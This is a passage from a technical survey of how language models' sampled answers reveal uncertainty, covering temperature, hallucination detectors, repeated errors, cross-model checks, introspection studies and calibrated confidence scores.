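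The result depends heavily on the model and the prompt format. With the Pythia models, the test had an AUROC of 0.53 or 0.54, no better than entropy. With LLaMA, removing the separator between the two copies of the text lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56. Ahdritz and colleagues inserted the separator to imitate finding the information in another document, so some dependence on it makes sense. But a method that relies on one special token may not transfer to other models.

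The labels are also imperfect because they depend on the larger model. If neither LLaMA model has learned where an obscure person was born, both are uncertain and the case is labeled aleatoric, even though the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which the method should detect.

Linear probes did much better than copying in this study. A probe that read LLaMA 7B's hidden states predicted, with an AUROC of 0.93 on Wikipedia and 0.79 on computer code, whether the 65B model would be nearly certain. Those figures are far above the probe results of Tomov and colleagues, probably because the task was easier. The probe had to recognise text with only one likely continuation, which a network may be able to do without knowing that continuation. Ahdritz and colleagues compared only tokens on which the small model had similar entropy, and for those tokens this recognition is what the two-prompt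 example requires. Such a probe would still miss a model that knows a question has many answers but doesn't know any of them.

#### Dependence between successive answers

Yadkori and colleagues proposed a related method in 2024 that works with complete answers. The software asks a question, adds the model's answer $y_1$ to the prompt, and asks again to get $y_2$. As Park and Cho present it for two answers, the method assumes that successive answers from the true distribution would be independent, so that $p^*(y_1, y_2) = p^*(y_1)\,p^*(y_2)$. Any dependence in the model's answers then comes from its own lack of knowledge. The mutual information measures that dependence:

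$$I = \sum_{y_1, y_2} p(y_1, y_2) \ln \frac{p(y_1, y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}.$$

Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability. If seeing its previous answer makes no difference, all four pairs of answers have probability 0.25 and $I$ is zero. If it repeats its previous answer 90% of the time, $I$ is 0.37 nats, and if it always repeats it, $I$ is 0.69 nats.

The independence assumption is doubtful for the questions the method is supposed to handle. Someone who has just named Elsa and hears the *Frozen* question again may well say Anna to avoid repeating themselves. A model that knew both princesses and always switched would have a mutual information of 0.69 nats, as high as a model that always repeated the earlier answer, because the formula measures dependence in either direction. A high score can therefore come from avoiding repetition rather than from ignorance.

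A second assumption is that a wrong answer in the prompt won't change the answer of a model that has learned the right one. Tomov and colleagues doubt this, citing research on how models handle conflicts between the prompt and what they learned in training. In their tests, the method did about as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA but lost most of its value on the ambiguous datasets. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found it the worst of their six scores on both AmbigQA and TriviaQA. The two studies used different measures of success, but their TriviaQA results differ enough to suggest that implementation details matter a great deal. For example, Park and Cho group answers by entailment, whereas the original method compared their words.

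### Adding noise inside the network

Temperature adds randomness only at the last step, after the network has computed its logits. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, add it earlier. They reason that slightly changing a network's parameters gives another network that fits the training data about as well. Comparing answers from many such networks should then give an approximate measure of Bayesian epistemic uncertainty without retraining.

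In their case study, they ran Llama-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on the GSM8K test set. For each of ten answers, they drew random numbers between 0 and 0.07 and added them to the activations (internal signals) in layers 20 to 32. This has nearly the same effect as changing some of the parameters. They used the same numbers in every layer because independent noise might cancel out.

At temperature zero, where all the variation came from the noise, the final answers varied more on problems the model got wrong. The researchers then combined noise with ordinary sampling at $T = 0.5$ and measured how well the entropy of the final answers detected errors.

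| Sampling | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.5$, no noise | 0.716 | 23.6% |
| $T = 0.5$ with noise | 0.761 | 24.1% |

The noise improved error detection without reducing accuracy. Liu and colleagues interpret the variation from noise as mainly epistemic and the variation from temperature as mainly aleatoric, and note that the two entropies correlated at only 0.58 across problems.

That interpretation is hard to accept for GSM8K, where each problem has one right answer. Each entropy there captures part of the model's missing ability in the loose sense. The comparison in the table also can't show whether noise is better than sampling at a higher temperature, which improved some scores in the studies described earlier.

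The assumption that noisy copies represent plausible networks is rough. A real posterior distribution would depend on the training data, allowing large changes to parameters that the data barely constrain and only tiny changes to others. Liu and colleagues instead set one noise range by hand. Noise can also make a knowledgeable model's answers vary. If Lyon and Marseille have nearly equal logits for the city prompt, a small disturbance can change which comes first, just as rounding errors changed the wording of the Feynman texts.

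### Clarifying the question first

Some questions have several good answers because they are ambiguous. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use the question "Who is the president of this country?" Their method has a language model write several clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", and then answer the question with each clarification added. Write $X$ for the question, $C$ for the clarification and $Y$ for the answer. The entropy of the answers, averaged over clarifications, splits into two terms:

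$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_C\, H(Y \mid X, C).$$

This has the same form as the Bayesian decomposition, with clarifications in place of networks, but the terms swap meanings. Disagreement between clarifications indicates ambiguity, which Hou and colleagues count as aleatoric. The uncertainty that remains after clarification is an estimate of the epistemic part.

Suppose someone asks when the series *The Office* ended, which could equally mean the British or the American version. If the model assigns probability 1 to a different year for each version, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, and all of it comes from the ambiguity. If the model instead assigns probability 0.5 to each of those two years for both versions, the total is still 0.69 nats, but specifying the version doesn't reduce it.

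Hou and colleagues point out that the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is valid only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. "Name a French city" breaks this assumption because the prompt is clear but has many good answers. Clarifying it does not reduce its 1.28 nats of uncertainty, so the method attributes them to ignorance, as it would for the birthplace prompt.

The ambiguity term is also flawed, because it depends on what the model knows. If a model knows only when the American version of *The Office* ended and gives that year for both versions, its answers agree and the ambiguity disappears from the estimate. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) calls this epistemic leakage. The term can also be too high when two clarifications mean the same thing but their wording leads the model to different answers.

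In a test for leakage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one set of clarifications for each question, and only the answering model varied. A pure measure of ambiguity would not depend on the answering model. But on AmbigQA, smaller models were worse than larger ones from the same family at detecting ambiguous questions, by up to 0.042 AUROC.

Nahum and colleagues propose leaving out the answers. Their method groups the clarifications by meaning and measures the entropy over the groups, as semantic entropy does for answers. Averaged over three datasets, its AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. On AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method of Hou and colleagues scored slightly higher, with 0.720 compared with 0.715. The new method's efficiency is more convincing than its gain in accuracy, since it needs 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.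 But it detects only ambiguity, and Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude clear questions with several valid answers.

Researchers also disagree about what to call this uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that Hou and colleagues describe ambiguity as irreducible and then recommend reducing it by asking the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prefer to call uncertainty epistemic whenever some available experiment, such as a question to the user, could reduce it. In their example, a model asked to write a post announcing a research job produces drafts that vary in length and tone until the user specifies both. On this view, the variety in the drafts shows a lack of knowledge about what the user wants rather than about the world.

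### Temperature as a creativity setting

A user who asks for a story without giving any details often mainly wants variety. People commonly describe temperature as the setting that makes a language model creative. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, with a top-k cut-off of 50 tokens.

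They chose five different stories at each temperature except the lowest, where the model produced only one besides its greedy story, for a total of 31. Each of 36 participants read five of them and rated how novel and how typical each was compared with the greedy story. Participants also rated each story's cohesion (how well its sentences and events fitted together) and coherence (how easy it was to follow). All four ratings used five-point scales.

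| Rating | Change per unit of temperature | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.31 | 0.14 |
| Typicality | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| Cohesion | −0.18 | 0.11 |
| Difficulty of following the story | +0.24 | 0.12 |

Peeperkorn and colleagues report that temperature correlates weakly with a story's novelty, moderately with its incoherence, and not at all with its cohesion or typicality. Both effects are small. Going from the lowest temperature to the highest raised novelty by about 0.6 points and incoherence by about 0.5.

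The words "weak" and "moderate" can mislead, because the researchers judged strength by how much of the variation in ratings their statistical model explained, including differences between participants. Judging by the slopes, temperature affected coherence slightly less than novelty. The lack of a relationship with cohesion is also uncertain, because 31 stories are too few to rule out a modest decline.

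The researchers also generated 100 stories at each temperature and compared them with the greedy story using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The stories from different temperatures overlapped heavily. Raising the temperature made an unusual story more likely to appear in a small sample, but it didn't produce kinds of story that were impossible at lower temperatures. The top-k cut-off may have contributed, since it excludes rare words at every temperature. The study used only one prompt and one model, which is now several generations old.

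#### Why variety and errors rise together

A single temperature applies to every position in a text, regardless of how many words would fit there. If a story begins with someone called Mara opening a door and seeing something, dozens of words could come next. A few lines later, when the text names her as the speaker, "Mara" is the only name that fits.

Suppose the model gives one word for the thing behind the door a probability of 0.3 and 70 others 0.01 each. For the name, suppose it gives "Mara" 0.97 and 30 wrong names 0.001 each. The table shows how temperature affects both positions. The effective number of words is the number of equally likely words that would have the same entropy.

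| Temperature | Effective number of words behind the door | Chance of a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 36 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 61 | 23% |
| 2 | 67 | 49% |

In this example, raising the temperature from 1.5 to 2 adds hardly any variety but doubles the chance of an error. No single temperature gives both a wide range of things behind the door and a reliable name. The model's distribution at $T = 1$ strongly favours the right name, so the errors at high temperature don't come from ignorance.

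### Random choices only where they are safe

An obvious remedy is to sample freely where many words fit and choose greedily where only one does. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, built such a system, which they call selective sampling. It relies on a quantity called sampling risk. Let $R(x)$ be 1 if the model reaches the right final answer when it continues greedily from the text $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. The sampling risk is

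$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[R(x, v)\big],$$

where $v$ is a randomly drawn next token, after which the model continues greedily. If greedy decoding leads to the right answer, but 30% of random draws at this position lead to a wrong one, the risk is 0.3.

One of their examples is a problem about the cost of sports equipment. After the model has written "So the cleats cost", the greedy choice for the next number is 20, which leads to the correct total of 115, while 30 leads to a wrong total of 105.

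Measuring the risk directly would require finishing the solution many times from every position. Troshin and colleagues did this only for a set of training problems, then trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's hidden states which positions were risky. When the model writes a new solution, it picks the most probable token wherever the classifier predicts high risk. Elsewhere it samples at the chosen temperature, with a cut-off called min-p that removes any token less than a tenth as probable as the top one.

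They tested the system with Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of mathematics problems. At each temperature, they generated 25 solutions per problem and measured their accuracy and the variety of wording among the correct ones. The table gives the area under the curve relating these two measures, so a higher number means a better trade-off between accuracy and variety. The entropy-based method also adjusts the temperature at every token, but it does so using the entropy of the next-token distribution.

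| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | MATH prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Entropy-based temperature | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Selective sampling did best on all three, although it made little difference at temperatures of 0.5 and below. It helped most at high temperatures, where it also kept the text more fluent. On GSM8K, it chose greedily at about 2% of positions at $T = 1$ and 17% at $T = 3$, if the published figures are fractions, as they appear to be. On the prealgebra problems, the share was between 37% and 44%.

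The weak result for the entropy-based method fits the earlier Lego example, in which entropy was the same before a choice of synonym as before a choice of date. Much of the information the classifier uses may be simple. A version that saw only the last few tokens, without the network's deeper hidden states, predicted risky positions on the prealgebra problems with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the full version. Recent words such as "cost" are presumably a strong hint that a number must follow.

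Sampling risk depends on what the model knows, but it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. If the model doesn't know how to solve a problem and its greedy answer is wrong, $R(x)$ is zero, so the risk is zero or negative. The risk is high only when the greedy answer is right and sampled answers are often wrong. For this reason, Troshin and colleagues trained the classifier only on problems that the model solved with greedy decoding.

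The method also needs a way to check the final answer, which is available in mathematics but not for stories. Troshin and colleagues leave creative writing to future work. A version for stories could treat a wrong name as an error, but a reader or another model would have to judge whether an unexpected plot turn was a mistake or made the story better.

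## Errors that every sample repeats

Varied answers suggest that a model is guessing, but a model can also repeat the same wrong answer in every sample. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same response in all ten samples for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD. Any score based on variation would rate those errors as certain.

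Agreement can still be good evidence if such errors are rare. For example, a model might answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If all its samples agree on 80% of those questions and on 12% of the other 300, they agree on 596 questions in total, and the shared answer is wrong on only 36 of them, or 6%.

On hard questions, agreement can be a much weaker sign that an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed the GPT-4.1 runs mentioned earlier and found that 48% of the high-agreement answers to GPQA questions were wrong, compared with an error rate of 52% over all the questions. Chance doesn't explain these errors, because on 28% of the questions the model was confidently wrong in every student's run. A few of the questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, which makes the model look somewhat worse than it is.

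### Why a model repeats a mistake

One cause of these errors is a misconception in the training text, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If 98% of the passages on the subject contained this claim, a base model that matched that proportion would give the wrong answer ten times in a row about 82% of the time.

Rewording the question may not help either. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, persisted across different prompts. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, far more errors changed with the prompt, as guesses would. The study also tested four detection scores, including perplexity and SelfCheckGPT, and on TruthfulQA all four had a statistically significant relationship with the consistency of the answers, but none had one with their correctness.

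A model can also make the same reasoning error every time. A price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up 4% lower, but a model that adds the percentages will always answer that it is unchanged. Althoubi found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. To check whether this was only because reasoning leaves a different set of problems unsolved, he kept the problems on which the model made at least two errors with reasoning on and at least two with it off. The wrong answers were still more alike with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

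He suggests that the chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer before the model writes it. In a predictor that combined six signals for the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer token raised the predicted chance that the answer was correct when reasoning was off and lowered it when reasoning was on.

Training can reward an answer whether or not it is true. For example, a shop's raters might prefer its chatbot to promise delivery in two days, although parcels take five. Many reinforcement-learning methods maximise the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the original model said "two days" 30% of the time and "five days" 70%, a reward one point higher for "two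 days" and a $\beta$ of 0.2 would raise the share of "two days" to 98%. The chatbot would then repeat the false promise in almost every sample, though training had given it no new information about delivery times.

Post-training can also sharpen the whole distribution without favouring any answer in advance. If a base model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, sharpening equivalent to a temperature of 0.1 raises the wrong answer's share to 98%. Ding suspects something like this in GPT-4.1 but doesn't identify the cause. In a rerun on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were both right 48% of the time, but average agreement was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for GPT-4.1 mini.

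### Certain errors about facts the model knows

A model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers by whether the model had learned the right answer and by how certain it was. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and also tested Gemma 2 27B.

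To test for knowledge, they asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at $T = 0.5$. They counted the model as having the knowledge if all six answers were right, and as lacking it if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6% of the questions got a mix of right and wrong answers.

They then put the known questions into different prompts, such as a polite request for help with a tricky question, and looked for wrong answers. With these everyday prompts, the base models got about 4 to 5% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7 to 11% of the known Natural Questions. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the plain prompt, but answered Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

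The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy over ten samples at $T = 1$. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9 to 43% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer counted as certain. These certain errors also recurred across prompts more than other errors did. For Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the sets of certain errors under two prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

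The 9 to 43% is a share of errors on known questions, and such errors are uncommon. If a model gets 5% of its known questions wrong and is certain in a fifth of those cases, it is both certain and wrong on 1% of known questions. The 9 to 43% also excludes misconceptions that the model repeats under every prompt.

The study offers some evidence of sharpening. About 20% of the errors that the base Mistral model made despite knowing the answer had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of such errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

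Simhi and colleagues repeated the semantic-entropy test on the Mistral models at $T = 0.5$ and, as expected at a lower temperature, found a larger number of certain errors than at $T = 1$. The number of such errors therefore depends partly on the temperature, but many remain at $T = 1$.

### How far the detectors drop

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They drew those samples at $T = 0.5$, so more errors qualify than would at $T = 1$. For example, if a one-token wrong answer has a probability of 0.85 at $T = 1$ and a single rival has the remaining 0.15, all 15 samples would be wrong about 9% of the time at $T = 1$ and 63% at $T = 0.5$.

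The researchers tested how well several methods separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over two datasets (TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions) and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained the probes, which read hidden states, on one dataset and tested them on the other.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
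|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe of the model's own hidden states | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly here, because Tan and colleagues selected errors whose samples didn't vary in meaning. If all the errors have zero entropy, a correct answer can only tie with them or look less certain, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. The other rows are more informative, because they show that token probabilities and the model's judgement of its own answer also got much worse. These errors are therefore hard to detect even for methods that don't compare samples.

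Self-consistent errors also seem to make up a larger share of mistakes in larger models. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

These models are now several generations old, and size is only one way models improve, but Ding's small test of newer models had a similar result. Of three Claude models, Opus 4.7 gave the most consistent answers across samples, but its most common answer was right on 58% of the questions, compared with 63% for the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. The test had only 48 questions, so the gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

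### Why more heat does not solve the problem

Raising the temperature can expose an error when the right answer's logit is not far below the wrong answer's. In the sharpening example, ten samples at $T = 1$ all give the wrong answer about 84% of the time. At $T = 3$ that happens only about 10% of the time, so the samples usually disagree and reveal the model's uncertainty.

Raising the temperature would make the alternative answer appear in samples in the delivery example too, but "two days" remains the most common answer at every temperature, so voting would still choose it.

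If the model gives the right answer very little probability, raising the temperature mostly produces other wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer's logit is 10 higher than the right answer's and 12 higher than those of 1,000 unrelated answers. At $T = 1$, the wrong answer has a probability of 99.4%. At $T = 2$, this falls to 29%, but only about 0.3% of the other answers drawn are right. If the fact was missing from the training data, nothing in training would give the right answer even this 2-logit lead over the unrelated ones.

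If the logits for a misconception match those for a well-known fact, the sampled answers vary by the same amount at every temperature, so no temperature setting can separate the two. Raising the temperature improves detection only if wrong answers tend to have a smaller lead in logits over their alternatives than right answers do. That is often true, which helps explain why higher temperatures improved the ranking of answers in some of the earlier tests.

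*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes training a model to vary its responses more when it is uncertain. This could make hidden alternatives easier to sample, but like raising the temperature, it doesn't help when the model is not uncertain about a wrong answer.

### Checking with a second model

A second model provides information that the first model's samples lack. Tan and colleagues had another model read each answer, trained a probe on its hidden states, and combined that probe's output with that of the first model's probe. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83.

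Much of the gain may come from using a more knowledgeable model to process the answers. With probes trained and tested on SciQ, a probe of Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states scored 0.825 on that model's own answers. Adding hidden states from Llama 3.2 3B raised the score to 0.845, and adding those from Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879. A probe of the 70B model alone scored 0.874, so including Qwen's hidden states improved the score by only 0.005.

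Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compute the perplexity of one model's answer from a second model's token probabilities, without training a probe. In their example, Llama 3 8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5 7B gives "1942" a low probability.

On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. On trivia, the results depended on which second model read the answers. When Llama 1B answered TriviaQA questions from memory, its own entropy had an AUROC of 0.84. The second-model score had an AUROC of 0.94 when Llama 3 8B read the answers and 0.74 when Qwen2.5 7B did. These tests included all kinds of errors, so they don't measure the gain on self-consistent errors alone.

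The check fails when both models make the same mistake, and studies disagree about how often that happens. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same error across samples, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that error too on only 9.6% of the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

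The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model got right, whereas the 87% covers only models that failed. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, so models can choose the same one by chance. Even so, when GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong in Ding's study, they chose the same option on 10 of 15 questions (67%), compared with the 31% expected by chance.

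Better models may be less useful as checks on each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In the Colombian study, the best single model was right on 90.5% of the questions. A vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

### Checking the network's internal state

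A model's hidden states contain some information about its repeated errors, since the probe in Tan and colleagues' table detects them with an AUROC of 0.75, well above semantic entropy's 0.46. However, the probe needs graded answers for training, and it does worse on repeated errors than on inconsistent ones, where its AUROC is 0.89. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A well-memorised misconception could therefore produce internal states similar to those of a well-memorised fact.

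Simhi and colleagues used internal states to correct answers as well as to detect errors. They computed the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers and added it to 48 of the network's attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. On TriviaQA, this corrected about 13 to 21% of the errors the model made when it knew the answer, but only 5 to 7% of those it made when it didn't. They also trained a probe on extra examples of certain errors made despite knowing the answer, and this probe improved on existing methods by 1 to 5% for those errors.

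*Semantic Energy* (2025) computes an uncertainty score directly from the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged at every temperature, so samples carry no information about the logits' overall level. Earlier research on other networks found that this level tends to be higher for familiar inputs. On questions where semantic entropy indicated confidence, the new score improved AUROC by more than 13% on average. However, the usual training loss doesn't directly control the overall level, so its meaning could differ between models.

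### Checking against documents

Unlike a probe or a change in temperature, retrieved documents can supply a fact that the network never learned. Gorbett and Jana tested models on TriviaQA with and without supporting text. The text raised accuracy from 21% to 41% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 42% to 55% for Llama 1B and from 59% to 65% for Qwen2.5 7B, but lowered it from 67% to 43% for Llama 3 8B.

These figures cover all errors, not only those repeated in every sample, so some of the corrected answers may have varied between samples. Documents are also a weak check on popular misconceptions, because a search may return pages that repeat them.

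## Turning variation between answers into a stated confidence

A user who reads one answer can't see how much the model's answers would vary if it answered ten times. To tell the user how far to trust that answer, a system needs a signal that varies with the question, matches accuracy and reaches the user. The signal must also keep matching accuracy as developers update the model, because further training can break the link between the two.

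The simplest source for such a signal would be the model's own report about itself.

### Reports about the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature. The model usually answered that it had none, and sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. It did better when told to write a short sentence about elephants and then decide from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and reported LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains and reported HIGH.

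Comșa and Shanahan call this a minimal example of introspection. By their definition, a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Here the temperature affects the sentence, which in turn affects the report. They reject another example, in which Gemini wrote a poem and then described a creative process that included reading it aloud several times. They offer the temperature reports as illustrations and didn't measure how often such reports are right.

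Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature. They asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a HIGH temperature after a crazy sentence and a LOW one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual temperature. In a second experiment, each model judged whether sentences that it or another model had written were generated at a low or high temperature. The models did no better than chance, and were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's.

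Song and colleagues compare the elephant example to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. Song and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for a process that gives a system more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) agrees with them. Both sides of the debate trace the reports to the generated text, so they disagree mostly about what to call the reports.

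This is difficult for the models because the sampling software applies the temperature only after the network has computed its logits, so the network never receives the number. It can only infer the temperature from the tokens that the software has drawn. In principle it could do this well, because it can compute its own probabilities for those tokens. For example, if one token has a probability of 1% at $T = 1$ and its only rival has 99%, the software is over 400 times as likely to draw the rare token at $T = 1.5$ as at $T = 0.5$. Another model could only estimate those odds from its own, different probabilities. But the experiments showed no sign that models use this advantage.

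Even an accurate report of a model's temperature would not show how confident the model is in an answer, because a fixed setting is the same for every question. The temperatures that models report do vary between prompts, but they follow the style of the writing rather than the model's uncertainty.

### Predictions of the model's own answers

The answer distribution is a better subject for a self-report because the network's own computations largely determine it. The adapters that Nakkiran and colleagues trained could often predict it for short mathematics answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses, such as the second character, without first writing the response or any reasoning. If a model asked to name an animal would say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfect prediction would give "a"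 a 70% chance of being the second character.

After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on new tasks. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When both models were trained to predict GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%.

The training used only answers at temperature 0, which show a model's top choice but not how close the alternatives were. Yet the trained models also learned to predict their spread of answers at $T = 1$. When Llama continued a sequence of animals, its predicted frequencies for the second character of its answer differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 8.7 points, down from 23.0 before training. GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were off by an average of 21.3 points. Llama improved less on other properties.

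Researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that models are good at predicting similar models and a model is most similar to itself. For a confidence signal, it matters more whether the predictions are accurate, and they were poor for long responses. The trained models did no better than guessing the most common outcome at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suspect that the network first computes its likely answer internally and then reads off the property. That would work only for answers short enough to compute without generating any text.

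Some newer models have a little of this ability without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked GPT 5.2 to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were much closer to its eventual choices than the decisions it made without reasoning were.

Models' broader tendencies seem harder for them to predict. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback or misuse a tool. The predictions barely correlated with the models' behaviour (0.04). Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them the same question about capable AI agents in general gave 0.28. The answers therefore contained little information specific to the model giving them.

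### Summaries of the possible answers

A percentage leaves out the other possible answers. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can describe them in words, for instance by saying that the answer is probably Paris but could be Toulouse or Marseille.

Their score, SelfReflect, measures whether such a summary contains the same information as 50 sampled answers. The software samples another answer, hides one word and has a second model predict that word twice, once from the summary and once from the 50 answers. The score is the average distance between the two predictions, so a lower score means a more faithful summary. When people chose the better of two summaries, the score matched the majority's choice nearly as well as the people agreed with one another.

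The table gives the scores, multiplied by 1,000, for three of the larger models on three sets of factual questions.

| Model | Greedy answer only | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

When these models summarized their possible answers without sampling them, their summaries were less faithful than the greedy answer, which usually mentions no alternatives. One reason is that the models often give the same answer every time, as Qwen did on half the questions, and the right summary is then that answer alone. In an analysis of the summaries Qwen wrote after reasoning, 36% of the questions had samples that agreed but a summary that listed alternatives. Four models trained to reason at length also wrote summaries that were less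 faithful than their own greedy answers.

Summarising ten answers actually sampled from the model beat the greedy answer for 18 of the 20 models in the study. On Natural Questions, the summaries included the right answer 76.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% for greedy answers, though a summary that names several possibilities is more likely to include the right one.

A model can also describe a distribution accurately but fail to follow it when answering. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model's error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03 when it described a target distribution, but between 0.43 and 0.52 when it had to follow that distribution by giving one answer at a time. So a model asked about its spread of answers might describe a sensible distribution that its answers don't follow.

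### The share of matching answers

Sampling a model's answers is the more reliable way to find out how much they vary. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could do this sampling itself, out of the user's sight, and then report the result.

If eight of ten answers match, the system could report 80% confidence, but for a post-trained model that is often too high. A developer can correct the figure with graded questions. Suppose that eight of ten answers matched on 400 of these questions, and that the matching answer was right on 260 of them. The system would then report 65% whenever eight of ten answers match, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

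The stated confidence varies with the question, matches accuracy on similar questions and is easy for a user to understand. But it may stop matching accuracy after further training, because a new version of the model may give more consistent answers without being right more often. The developer would have to grade a new set of answers for each version.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute, although Farquhar and colleagues say that the roughly tenfold increase for semantic entropy is often comparable to that of having a model reason step by step. The waiting time needn't grow as much. In the SelfReflect tests, sampling and summarising ten answers took 3.65 seconds on average, compared with 1.56 seconds for one greedy answer.

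### When to stay silent

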